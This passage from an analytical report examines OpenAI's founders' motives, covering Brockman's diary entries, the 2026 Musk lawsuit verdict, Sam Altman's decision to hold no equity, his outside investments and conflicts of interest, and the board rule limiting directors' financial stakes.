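Brockman's question about $1 billion helps show what a founder might have thought a stake in OpenAI was worth. OpenAI still had no product to sell, but at least one founder could already imagine a fortune of that size, and it would be surprising if Altman, who invested in start-ups for a living, could not. The note is still evidence of Brockman's motives, not Altman's, and Altman is the founder who later went without shares.

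After the talks collapsed, Brockman told Zilis, for Musk's benefit, that he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". Altman told her he was happy to keep it too. On 6 November, after a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp". He did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that perhaps they should "flip to a for profit".

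Musk's lawyers said these entries proved that the co-founders had reassured a donor while secretly planning to do the opposite. OpenAI disputed this in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which published more of the 6 November notes. It says Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to quit for a time or recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. On this account, Brockman was explaining to himself why he could not honestly accept, and he and Sutskever never did. OpenAI adds that Musk and his key staff already knew the two men preferred a for-profit.

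The longer extracts make the entries look less damning. Brockman ranked a public benefit corporation "w/ appropriate control structure" first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to start something else third. Sutskever said he had "some pref for b-corp" but could be happy in a nonprofit. Altman's views were "weakly held", and he cared more about keeping the other two motivated. He said they should work out the b-corp if those two were not going to be happy with the nonprofit. Brockman also wrote that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that he said at the trial this line was about whether to force Musk off the board, which they did not do.

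OpenAI's explanation does not account for everything. The company's post left out both of Brockman's remarks about money. He testified that in his reflections he was trying to work out whether he would be satisfied with his working life. That is believable of a diary, but making billions could well have been part of what would satisfy him. The explanation also does not change the fact that he was telling Musk he would like to continue with the nonprofit within weeks of concluding that he wanted something else.

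Whether he deceived Musk depends partly on how much the reassurances promised. Musk had demanded a firm commitment, and "enthusiastic" and "like to continue" express only a preference. A careful reader might have noticed the difference, but Musk had threatened to stop paying and then received two friendly messages, so he might reasonably have thought he had the commitment he wanted.

Musk's side also quoted selectively. His court filing said he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. But in the notes of the September 2017 call that OpenAI published, Musk asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" in the form of a company. He wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form" and said that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground".

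Brockman used the same phrase in an email to Musk in January 2018, calling the moral high ground "our biggest tool". He wrote that to keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, since its duty should be to humanity. He also described the disadvantages of being a nonprofit. OpenAI was losing recruits almost entirely over pay, and the wealthy people he had approached were much keener to invest than to donate. Brockman was writing to a donor he wanted to keep, so the email is weaker evidence of his real views than the diary. But it does show that he saw a practical benefit in looking principled, which is B in the previous section's inequality.

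On the nonprofit form, the messages are more consistent with founders who expected to revise the arrangement than with founders who meant to be bound by it. By July 2017 Brockman had a date for leaving it, and Altman was willing to leave it if his colleagues wanted to. The founders were much less flexible about control. They gave up the chance of a well-funded company, and risked losing their largest donor, to avoid putting Musk in charge. They had reasons of both principle and self-interest to refuse, since Musk's terms would have left them with less power and, in Brockman's view, less money. The emails predate OpenAI's 2019 rule on directors' stakes, so they are only indirect evidence of what the founders meant by it.

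### How the lawsuit ended

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, saying he would pursue AGI at Tesla. He founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued in 2024, alleging that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reject his claims without a trial. It argued that nobody had made a misrepresentation on which Musk could sue, that he had not justifiably relied on what the founders told him, and that he had sued too late.

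The judge denied the motion in January 2026, allowing Musk's claims of fraud, constructive fraud, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment to go forward, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026) reported. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026) notes that she thought Brockman's entries could bear several interpretations, one of which would support fraud. At that stage a judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the party resisting the motion, in this case Musk, so her ruling was not a finding that Brockman had committed fraud.

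The trial began in late April. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no smoking-gun document after two weeks of testimony, and the judge remarked that the case came down to whom the jurors believed. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the deadline for suing, so they did not have to decide whom to believe. The jury was advisory, so the judge had the final word, and she accepted the finding the same day, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) gives the deadline as three years.

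A time limit of this kind generally runs from when the person suing learned, or should have learned, of the alleged wrong, so the relevant evidence was about what Musk knew. According to the order that FindLaw published, Altman sent him draft terms for OpenAI's for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk replied to neither, but he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. But the judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap on investors' profits, or had told him that OpenAI had moved almost all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit.

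The jury's verdict does not establish what the founders intended. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* reports that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on their verdict form. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they ruled on two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. They did not rule on fraud, the claim most likely to have produced a finding about intent, because a broken promise is fraudulent only if the person making it never meant to keep it.

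Musk was therefore right to complain, in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, that the court had ruled on a "calendar technicality" and not on the merits. He also said there was no doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, but the jury did not find that. Nor did it clear OpenAI's founders or accept the company's lawyers' argument that Musk had donated without conditions.

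Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. According to Fortune, the judge suggested that he would have difficulty because the date of his deadline to sue was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. Even if he won on that point, another trial would have to address what the founders had meant in 2015 or 2017.

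## Sam Altman's decision to hold no OpenAI equity

Altman says he owns no OpenAI shares directly, and he said the same at the Musk trial. But he has had small interests through two investment funds, and over the years he has given several reasons for not taking more.

### His pay and indirect interests

At a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI," according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, and Altman said he was doing the job because he loved it.

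Altman's salary is low, though it would cover more than health insurance. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, gives his 2024 salary as $76,001. That is about $37 an hour for a standard working year, less than the $60 an hour OpenAI has advertised for a software internship. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received stock worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025.

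The statement about equity was accurate for shares in his own name, but it left out his indirect interests. Altman had money in a Y Combinator fund that had made what OpenAI's website called a "small investment" in the company. The website described this as his "only interest" in OpenAI, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman's OpenAI Equity Through Sequoia*. In late 2024 he told the interviewer Bari Weiss about another small stake, previously unknown to the public, which he had held through a fund run by the investment firm Sequoia and had since sold.

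Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, cross-examined Altman in May 2026 and challenged him for telling senators that he had no equity without mentioning his indirect interest (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Altman confirmed in court that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator. Altman's lawyers later accused Molo of making "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew.

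Molo was right that the Senate answer was incomplete, but Altman was not keeping the Y Combinator interest secret. He called it "immaterial" at a Bloomberg conference a month after the hearing. *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023) reports that Altman had given the New York Times much the same account in March, before he testified. The Sequoia stake is harder to excuse, because if he still held it in 2023, he was wrong to present the Y Combinator interest as the only thing he stood to gain.

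Both interests appear to have been small compared with what a founder might normally own. The title of a May 2026 post by the technology writer John Gruber, *Y Combinator's Stake in OpenAI (0.6%?)*, tentatively puts Y Combinator's stake at 0.6%, which would be worth about $5.1 billion at OpenAI's mid-2026 valuation of $852 billion. Altman would need about a fifth of that stake to have $1 billion from it, and 1% of it would bring him about $51 million, more than most people will ever earn. So his description of a "tiny, tiny sliver" is plausible.

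### The reasons he has given

According to Robison, Altman's original reason for holding no equity was that OpenAI wanted most of its directors to be independent of the company, and he was one of the independent directors. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) listed the board's independent majority among the provisions that kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and added that independent directors held no equity.

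OpenAI's rule allowed a minority of directors to hold stakes, so Altman could own shares as chief executive if few enough other directors did. In November 2023 the board had six members, three of whom (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) were executives. If all three had held shares, only half the directors would have been without a stake, and the rule required a majority. Altman's lack of equity could therefore have kept the board within the rule at that point.

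Altman no longer has to go without equity for most of the OpenAI foundation's directors to have no stake in the company. OpenAI now lists seven independent directors of the foundation, plus Altman, so if he owned shares, the other seven would still have no stake.

He also said at the Bloomberg conference that he had "enough money", and complained that this was hard to get across to people. Forbes put his fortune at $3.1 billion in early 2026, according to Fore, and in 2024 he signed the Giving Pledge, promising to donate at least half his wealth. He testified that he gave OpenAI's nonprofit $3.75 million when it started, before it had any equity to give him, and that he later gave early employees equity interests of his own worth "a multiple of that".

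Having enough money does not fully explain why someone would turn down shares. A person who plans to give away a fortune could take the shares and choose which causes to donate them to. By taking none, Altman left that value to OpenAI's other holders, including Microsoft. He had also cared in the past about how OpenAI divided its equity. He testified that Musk's proposed split during the 2017 negotiations frustrated him because it did not reflect the work he and the other co-founders had done, and that he "really wanted to stand up for Greg and Ilya".

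In 2023 Altman said that even without equity he got "a lot of selfish benefit" from running OpenAI, and he mentioned having an impact, being in the room for interesting conversations and having an interesting life. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator and a mentor to Altman, had given the New York Times two explanations that spring for why Altman would work on something that would not make him richer: he probably had enough money already, and "he likes power".

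Three years later, Vanity Fair asked Altman whether he did the job for power, and he said that this "would be closer to true", as Dina reports. He said he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world, and to leave a mark. Brockman and Sutskever had asked him in 2017 about his political goals, and at the trial he testified that he had been thinking of running for governor of California.

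In the same interview he said he regretted going without equity because it had turned out to be a "big trust-destroying thing", since most people do not think about money as he does. He said he used to be very motivated by money but that there was no more "stuff" he wanted. In 2023 he had already wondered aloud about taking a single share so that he would never have to answer the question again. Both times he was bothered by the suspicion and did not complain about the money he had missed.

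These explanations are mostly compatible. The board's composition gave Altman a reason to go without shares, his wealth meant he could afford to, and the job still brought him influence and interesting work. But none of these is a reason to refuse shares permanently. The board reason no longer applies, and the others explain only why he could do without equity. A founder who wanted to constrain himself would more naturally argue that owning shares might bias his judgement towards profit. The board explanation comes closest to this, but it concerns how many directors have a stake, so Altman could have one if enough of the others did not.

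### The 7% stake that OpenAI considered

In September 2024, while OpenAI was planning to restructure, Bloomberg reported that the company had considered giving Altman a 7% stake. The news was awkward for him because, as Fortune (2024) noted, he had repeatedly pointed out that he had none.

*Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that Altman told employees there was no plan to give him a "giant equity stake" and added, "There are no current plans here." He and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, both said investors were concerned that he had no equity. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the directors had discussed whether giving Altman equity would be good for the company and its mission, but had not discussed specific figures or made a decision.

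Taylor's statement confirms Bloomberg's report that the board was considering equity for Altman, but not the 7% figure. Altman's denial is compatible with both, because he ruled out a giant stake and any current plan but not a smaller stake or a later plan. That December, he and OpenAI again denied any plan to give him equity, according to Best of AI.

The restructuring closed in October 2025. *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that it gave the nonprofit a stake worth $130 billion. This would have been a convenient time to give Altman shares, because OpenAI was already replacing everybody else's capped interests with ordinary stock. He got none, and in February 2026 Fore still described him as having no equity.

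When OpenAI announced its confidential filing in June 2026, it said a listing "may be a while" away, the Associated Press reported. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reports that Altman later cited concerns about AI safety as his reason for not listing that year. By early December, OpenAI had announced no share grant, stock option or new pay plan for him, though it may have discussed one privately. The confidential filing keeps its top executives' pay and shareholdings from the public for now, but OpenAI will have to publish them in a prospectus before it can list.

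Some officials have treated Altman's lack of shares as a problem. In 2026 the attorneys general of several Republican-led states asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to look into his possible conflicts of interest. They argued that because he has no direct equity, his financial interests are only partly aligned with OpenAI's, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. His stakes of more than $2 billion in companies that had done business with OpenAI added to their concern, as The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports. Investors had expressed a similar worry in 2024.

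### What the missing shares were worth

The 7% figure gives a rough idea of how much money was at stake.

| Date | OpenAI's valuation | Value of 7% |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $27 billion | $1.9 billion |
| September 2024 | $150 billion | $10.5 billion |
| October 2025 | about $500 billion | about $35 billion |
| June 2026 | $852 billion | about $60 billion |

The October 2025 valuation comes from the nonprofit's 26% stake, which was worth $130 billion. All these values exclude the effect of dilution, which shrinks existing holders' percentages when a company issues new shares. If new shares had diluted a 7% stake from September 2024 by a fifth, the remaining 5.6% would have been worth about $48 billion in June 2026. Altman would also have owed tax on it, and he might have had to stay at OpenAI for years to earn the full stake.

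We can't conclude that Altman knowingly gave up $60 billion in 2019. The 7% figure comes from reports published in 2024, and he might have received much more or much less had he asked for equity in 2019. Equity offered in 2019 was also subject to the profit cap, so even a 7% stake granted then would not have entitled him to 7% of the company's full future value.

More importantly, nobody in 2019 could have known how valuable OpenAI would become. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Altman thought OpenAI had a 5% chance of being worth $100 billion and would otherwise be worth nothing. Ignoring the cap, a 7% stake would then have had an expected value of $350 million. That is a lot of money to give up, but $60 billion is about 170 times as much.

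Altman probably did not think the shares were worthless. Two years earlier, Brockman had wondered what would take him to $1 billion, and OpenAI's leaders would have had little reason to set a cap as high as 100 times the first investors' money unless they thought enormous returns were at least possible.

Unlike Altman, Brockman and Sutskever took equity in OpenAI, 1% of which was worth about $8.5 billion at the mid-2026 valuation. They had worked on the same mission under the same nonprofit, so neither the mission nor the legal structure required a founder to go without shares. Altman's choice is therefore more informative about him than it would have been if OpenAI had asked everyone to forgo equity.

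By September 2024, uncertainty about the company's future was a much weaker excuse. Altman knew that investors were prepared to value OpenAI at $150 billion, which would make a 7% stake worth $10.5 billion. If he turned down a stake then, he knowingly gave up billions of dollars. But neither he nor Taylor said that he had turned one down, and Taylor's statement suggests that the directors had not yet offered him one.

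### Whether he renounced equity or put it off

No known contract, law or company rule prevents OpenAI from giving Altman shares later. The board discussed doing so in 2024, and Taylor presented it as a question of what would benefit the company and its mission, not as something OpenAI had promised never to do. Investors would probably not have objected, because they worried that he had too little at stake. In 2019, a founder in Altman's position could therefore reasonably have expected to be able to change his mind. By the test of permanence, he may have only postponed taking equity, not given it up.

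The best reply is that Altman has gone about seven years without equity. In that time OpenAI grew from a company with no successful product into one of the most valuable in the world, and he was its chief executive for all but five days. If he was only waiting for the shares to become valuable, he had good opportunities to ask for some in 2023, in 2024 and during the recapitalisation.

Waiting was also expensive for Altman, even if he eventually gets a grant. Companies often pay executives in stock options, which let them buy shares later at a price fixed when the options are granted. If OpenAI gave Altman options on 7% of the company at a valuation of $852 billion and it rose to $1 trillion, he would gain about $10 billion, while someone who had owned 7% outright all along would have $70 billion. OpenAI could make up the difference by giving him free shares, but that would cost the other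 shareholders about $60 billion, and they would be far more likely to object than they would have been to a grant in 2019. So he probably can't recover everything he has forgone, whatever he intended.

Legal pressures may explain some of Altman's restraint, though. Once Musk had sued, a multibillion-dollar equity grant would have helped him persuade a jury that Altman was enriching himself at a charity's expense. OpenAI also had to negotiate its restructuring with two attorneys general responsible for protecting the charity's interests. Even a chief executive who badly wanted shares might have waited until the lawsuit and the negotiations were over.

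The stronger those pressures were, the less the years without a grant reveal. Suppose an observer initially thinks Altman is equally likely to have renounced equity or merely put it off. If someone putting it off would have had a 50% chance of taking shares by now, the observer should raise the probability of renunciation from 50% to 67%. If the lawsuit and the negotiations meant that such a person would have had only a 20% chance of taking them, the probability of renunciation should rise only to 56%. These numbers are again invented, but they illustrate why his record since 2024 may be weaker evidence than its length implies. The trial ended in May 2026 and the restructuring is complete, so it would be more revealing if he still had no shares, and no promise of any, when OpenAI publishes its prospectus.

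## What Altman could gain without OpenAI shares

A chief executive who owns no shares can still benefit from the company's success. Altman has invested in hundreds of start-ups, some of which do business with OpenAI. For several years he also legally owned an investment fund that carried OpenAI's name. Running OpenAI also gives him influence that few people have. The more he gained in these ways by going without equity, the less he sacrificed overall, and the less we can infer about his intentions from that sacrifice.

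But some of these gains would have come to him even if he had taken shares. Brockman did take shares, and he also holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, as the House Oversight Committee (2026) noted in a letter to Altman. The committee also cited a Reuters report whose headline puts Brockman's OpenAI stake at nearly $30 billion. OpenAI evidently did not make its executives choose between its own shares and other companies', so Altman could probably have had both. His outside wealth made it easier to give up equity, but he did not receive that wealth in exchange. It may also tempt him to steer OpenAI's business towards companies he partly owns, which is a separate worry.

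### Companies that deal with OpenAI

During the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The Star reports that the largest at the end of 2025 were $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion power company, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops drugs against ageing. OpenAI can make such a company more valuable by becoming its customer or by making other investors more interested in it. The AI boom can also raise the company's value. In *Sam Altman’s Tangle of Investments*, Mascarenhas pointed out that Altman said he did not need money from OpenAI while holding many investments that he expected to make him much richer.

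Helion is the most important case. Altman became its chairman in 2015, invested $375 million in 2021 and owns roughly a third of it, according to GeekWire. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for the deal. The two companies signed an agreement on future power supplies in 2024 and another in March 2026, the month he left Helion's board, but OpenAI has not yet received any power.

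Altman said he had recused himself from the 2024 deal "on both sides", meaning at each company. When Molo asked what his recusals covered, he answered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That left him free to suggest a deal and argue for it. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that he also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at around $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Some employees avoided the internal channel set up to discuss it because they feared a court might one day read their messages.

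OpenAI declined to invest, but it obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's power by 2035, and Helion has cited that contract to prospective investors. In June 2026, Helion (2026) announced that it had raised $465 million at a $15.5 billion valuation. According to Reuters' *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (2026), this was nearly three times its January 2025 valuation.

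If the new shares diluted Altman's Helion stake proportionally, it is now worth about $4.6 billion. 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese article that draws on American press reports, puts it at $4.1 billion or more. This wealth is on paper, and Helion has no revenue. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that by September the company was hedging about when it would sell electricity.

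Reddit, the discussion site, was publicly traded, so the effect of its deal with OpenAI is easier to measure. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Listed as Major Reddit Shareholder in IPO Filing* (2024) reported that entities affiliated with Altman held 8.7% of Reddit, or about 12.2 million shares, shortly before it listed. On 16 May 2024, Reddit and OpenAI announced a partnership that gave ChatGPT access to Reddit's posts. Reddit's shares had closed that day at $56.38, according to Fortune (2024), and TechSpot reported that they rose 11% in evening trading after the news. If Altman still held all his shares, his stake gained about $75 million in value that evening.

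When OpenAI announced its partnership with Reddit, it disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and said that its chief operating officer had led the partnership and its independent directors had approved it. OpenAI did not mention that Altman had taken part in the negotiations. According to GeekWire, he testified in 2026 that the talks began as mediation over a possible lawsuit, and that the directors wanted him there because he knew the background best. He called the arrangement a "standard corporate recusal" because other people were in the room and the board would approve the final terms. Most people would expect a recused executive to stay out of the room. Altman had sold his Reddit stake by the end of 2025.

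A large contract does not necessarily mean a large gain for Altman. OpenAI agreed a $10 billion computing deal with the chip maker Cerebras, but his stake in Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million at the end of 2025. Even if its value has since risen sixfold, as 新智元 reports, he has gained less than $20 million. How much Stripe and Retro have benefited from their deals with OpenAI can only be guessed.

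### The official inquiries

The House Oversight Committee wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026 as part of an investigation into whether nonprofits' money inflates the value of companies in which their executives hold interests. It asked for a briefing and for all OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. It also asked for the records of an audit committee that the board had created, after Altman's return in 2023, to review such conflicts. Four days later, the Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine his dealings before OpenAI listed. *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO* (Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin, 2026) quotes their letter, in which they accused him of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest".

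OpenAI has responded that Altman disclosed his interests and stood aside. Taylor, the board's chair, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies. He may have been so with the present board, but the Journal reported that the directors who dismissed him in 2023 had complained of how little they knew about his investments. OpenAI has not published details of the safeguards it introduced afterwards, so outsiders cannot check whether he followed them.

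The inquiries have a political side, since Musk competes with OpenAI and the committee's chairman had supported Musk's work in government. The letters make accusations and request documents, but they do not establish wrongdoing. More evidence should come with OpenAI's stock market listing, because a company's prospectus must disclose significant deals in which its executives have an interest. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the listing to bring closer scrutiny of these deals.

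### The OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI launched its Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies. The fund raised about $175 million from Microsoft and other outside investors. Altman legally owned its general partner, the entity that runs a fund and makes its investments, which gave him legal authority over the investors' money. Ian Hathaway, one of the fund's managers, took control in the spring of 2024.

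General partners usually keep a share of the profits, often 20%, but Altman testified that he never received any money from the fund. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, he said he had held the position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and holding it would have had adverse consequences for anyone with equity. If so, he got control of the fund because he had no shares.

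The fund could not have replaced OpenAI shares, even on ordinary commercial terms. If it had tripled in value, its profit would have been $350 million, and a 20% share of that would have been $70 million. The fund is more important as evidence about disclosure, because Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in 2024 that he had not told the board he owned it.

### Power and help for other ventures

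Altman has been open about enjoying the job, calling OpenAI "the most interesting and amazing cool thing to work on" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. The position has also become extremely powerful. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, describes a November funding round that would make OpenAI one of the most valuable companies in the world. Its chief executive helps decide which AI systems more than a billion people can use, and heads of government want to meet him.

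Altman's power explains why he might work for a small salary, but he would have had most of that power even with shares, because a chief executive who owns shares has the same office and the same meetings. His vote on OpenAI's board is a partial exception. The 2019 rule kept directors with a financial stake out of some votes, so Altman had more say without shares.

His position at OpenAI may also have helped his other companies. While SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to also back Helion, according to Business Today. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, handled the resulting deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. Son may have believed in fusion, or he may have wanted to please Altman because SoftBank was about to invest in OpenAI. Altman also approached the rocket maker Stoke Space, in which his family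 office had invested, and proposed that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake. People close to OpenAI later said those talks were no longer active.

Altman can benefit from rising start-up valuations without selling his shares. He has pledged start-up shares as security for a line of credit from JPMorgan, which he has used to make more investments. If the pledged shares rise in value, he may be able to borrow more. He would not benefit this way from Merge Labs, a company he helped establish to connect brains with computers. OpenAI has backed it, and he sits on its board but holds no equity in it.

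The evidence that his access to governments has made him money is weaker. Stenlund (2026), in *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag*, reports that the US government plans to invest $175 million in Helion, which would be the Commerce Department's largest investment in a single fusion company. Altman's standing in Washington might have helped, but Helion's other backers include people with ties to President Trump, and no public evidence connects the investment to Altman's work at OpenAI.

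### Recruits, donors and the public

Altman's lack of equity could also have helped OpenAI by making its promises easier to believe. A researcher may be more willing to join, and a regulator more willing to listen, if the chief executive does not stand to become a billionaire from the company. This benefit depends directly on his having no shares. Most of the money it brings in goes to OpenAI's shareholders, while Altman, who has almost no stake, gets the reputation and a stronger company to run.

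It is hard to find much sign of this benefit in hiring. Going by the stock awards that Fore reports, anyone who joined because Altman had no shares was also very well paid in shares. Donations are an even less likely benefit. OpenAI depended on donors mainly before 2019, and at that time it had no equity for Altman to refuse. The nonprofit's wealth now consists largely of its stake in the company. Altman valued that stake at more than $200 billion in testimony reported in *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*.

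The effect on public trust seems to have changed over time. When Altman said in 2023 that he had no equity, Senator Kennedy joked that he needed an agent, a friendly reception for a technology executive at a Senate hearing. By 2026 the attorneys general were citing his lack of equity as a reason for suspicion, and Altman thought it had made people trust him less. Investors had never liked it much. Andy Harrison, head of the venture capital firm S32, told Fortune in 2024 that a chief executive whose interests differed from investors' would normally be a concern. So B, the gain from being believed, may have been positive when Altman first went without shares and negative by the time they were worth a fortune.

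### How much his holdings would have to rise

Suppose Altman gave up a stake worth $10 billion, roughly the value of 7% of OpenAI in September 2024. Suppose also, in his critics' favor, that every dollar OpenAI adds to his other holdings counts against that sacrifice, even though he might have had both the stake and those gains. The table shows how much four of the holdings would have to grow from their end-of-2025 value to produce a $10 billion gain.

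| Holding | Value at end of 2025 | Value needed | Multiple of 2025 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | $1.65 billion | $11.65 billion | 7 |
| Stripe | $633 million | $10.6 billion | 17 |
| Retro Biosciences | $258 million | $10.3 billion | 40 |
| Cerebras | $3.2 million | $10 billion | about 3,100 |
| All four together | $2.5 billion | $12.5 billion | 5 |

OpenAI would have to cause all of this growth. Ignoring dilution, Helion would need to be worth about $38 billion if it did, or about $71 billion if OpenAI caused only half of the rise. Investors valued Helion at $15.5 billion in June 2026. By then, Altman's stake had gained between $2.5 billion and $3 billion since the end of 2025, but OpenAI wasn't responsible for all of that gain. Helion had also agreed to sell power to Microsoft, and Reuters linked the funding round to surging demand for electricity from data centres in general.

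If OpenAI had made the investment it declined, at a valuation of $35 billion, Altman's share of Helion would have been worth between $10 billion and $12 billion, a gain of roughly $9 billion on paper. One decision by OpenAI could have nearly made up for the $10 billion. But he could hardly have sold a third of the company at that price when it had no revenue. The OpenAI shares he had gone without were also worth far more than $10 billion by then. At November's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, 7% of OpenAI would be worth $87.5 billion before dilution, and his actual gain on Helion is about 3% of that.

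Sums much smaller than $10 billion can create a conflict of interest. The $75 million that Altman apparently gained on the evening of the Reddit announcement is less than 1% of that, but it is nearly a thousand times his annual salary. OpenAI's directors have good reason to keep him away from such deals, even though his gains from them are far smaller than the value of the equity he went without.

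## OpenAI's rule that most directors hold no financial stake

Altman's lack of shares also mattered to OpenAI's board, because the company limited how many directors could hold them. When OpenAI created its profit-making arm in March 2019, it left the nonprofit's directors in charge but allowed only a minority of them to hold financial stakes in the new partnership at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, which OpenAI said included any decision to pay money out to investors and employees.

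The founders had not needed such rules before. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit sent to California's attorney general, includes its bylaws of January 2016, which have only a general provision on conflicts of interest. A contract that benefited a director could be valid if a majority of the disinterested directors knew of the interest and approved, or if the contract was fair to the nonprofit. The bylaws also allowed no more than seven directors. OpenAI had eight by March 2019, so it must have amended the bylaws by then and may have changed other terms too.

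In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI never deliberately chose to let self-appointed directors overrule its investors, but ended up with this arrangement because it had started as a nonprofit. This fairly describes the nonprofit's control, but OpenAI added the limits on directors' financial stakes. Those limits are therefore better evidence of what the founders wanted in 2019, although lawyers may have recommended them to protect the nonprofit's tax exemption.

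### A vote to delay a product

The nonprofit controlled the business through a chain of companies, traced by three specialists in nonprofit law in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024). The nonprofit owned OpenAI GP LLC, which managed both the partnership in which employees and outside investors held interests and a further company in which Microsoft had a minority share. The nonprofit's directors therefore had the final say over OpenAI's products.

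Suppose OpenAI's safety researchers had asked in October 2023 for six more months to test a new model, and the delay would have cost $500 million in revenue. The board had six members at the time.

| Director | Held OpenAI shares | Could vote on a conflict | Other interests and ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Not directly | Yes | Chief executive, with stakes in companies that dealt with OpenAI |
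| Greg Brockman | Yes | No | OpenAI's president |
| Ilya Sutskever | Yes | No | OpenAI's chief scientist |
| Adam D'Angelo | No | Yes | Ran Quora, which offered its own AI chat platform |
| Tasha McCauley | No | Yes | Adviser to a research centre on AI governance |
| Helen Toner | No | Yes | Adviser to the same centre |

The 2016 bylaws let any two directors call a special meeting at 48 hours' notice, so the outside directors could have raised the matter without Altman's permission. Brockman and Sutskever would have had to sit out the vote because the delay would cost shareholders money. If a simple majority of the remaining four was enough, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner would all have had to agree to impose a delay that Altman opposed. If one of them had sided with him, the vote would have tied and the launch could have gone ahead.

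Had Altman held shares and been unable to vote, two of the three outside directors could have imposed the delay.

OpenAI did not explain in its announcement who would decide whether a vote involved a conflict. If the directors had treated the delay as routine management, all six could have voted and the three founders could have blocked it. Other decisions could more clearly set an investor's interests against the mission. For example, the board had the power to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, at which point Microsoft's licences would no longer apply (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*).

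The directors owed their legal duty to the nonprofit and its charitable purpose. OpenAI had also written the mission's priority into the for-profit company's operating agreement. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2025) explained to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that this changed the company's duties to match the nonprofit's. The directors could therefore delay a product for safety even if investors lost money.

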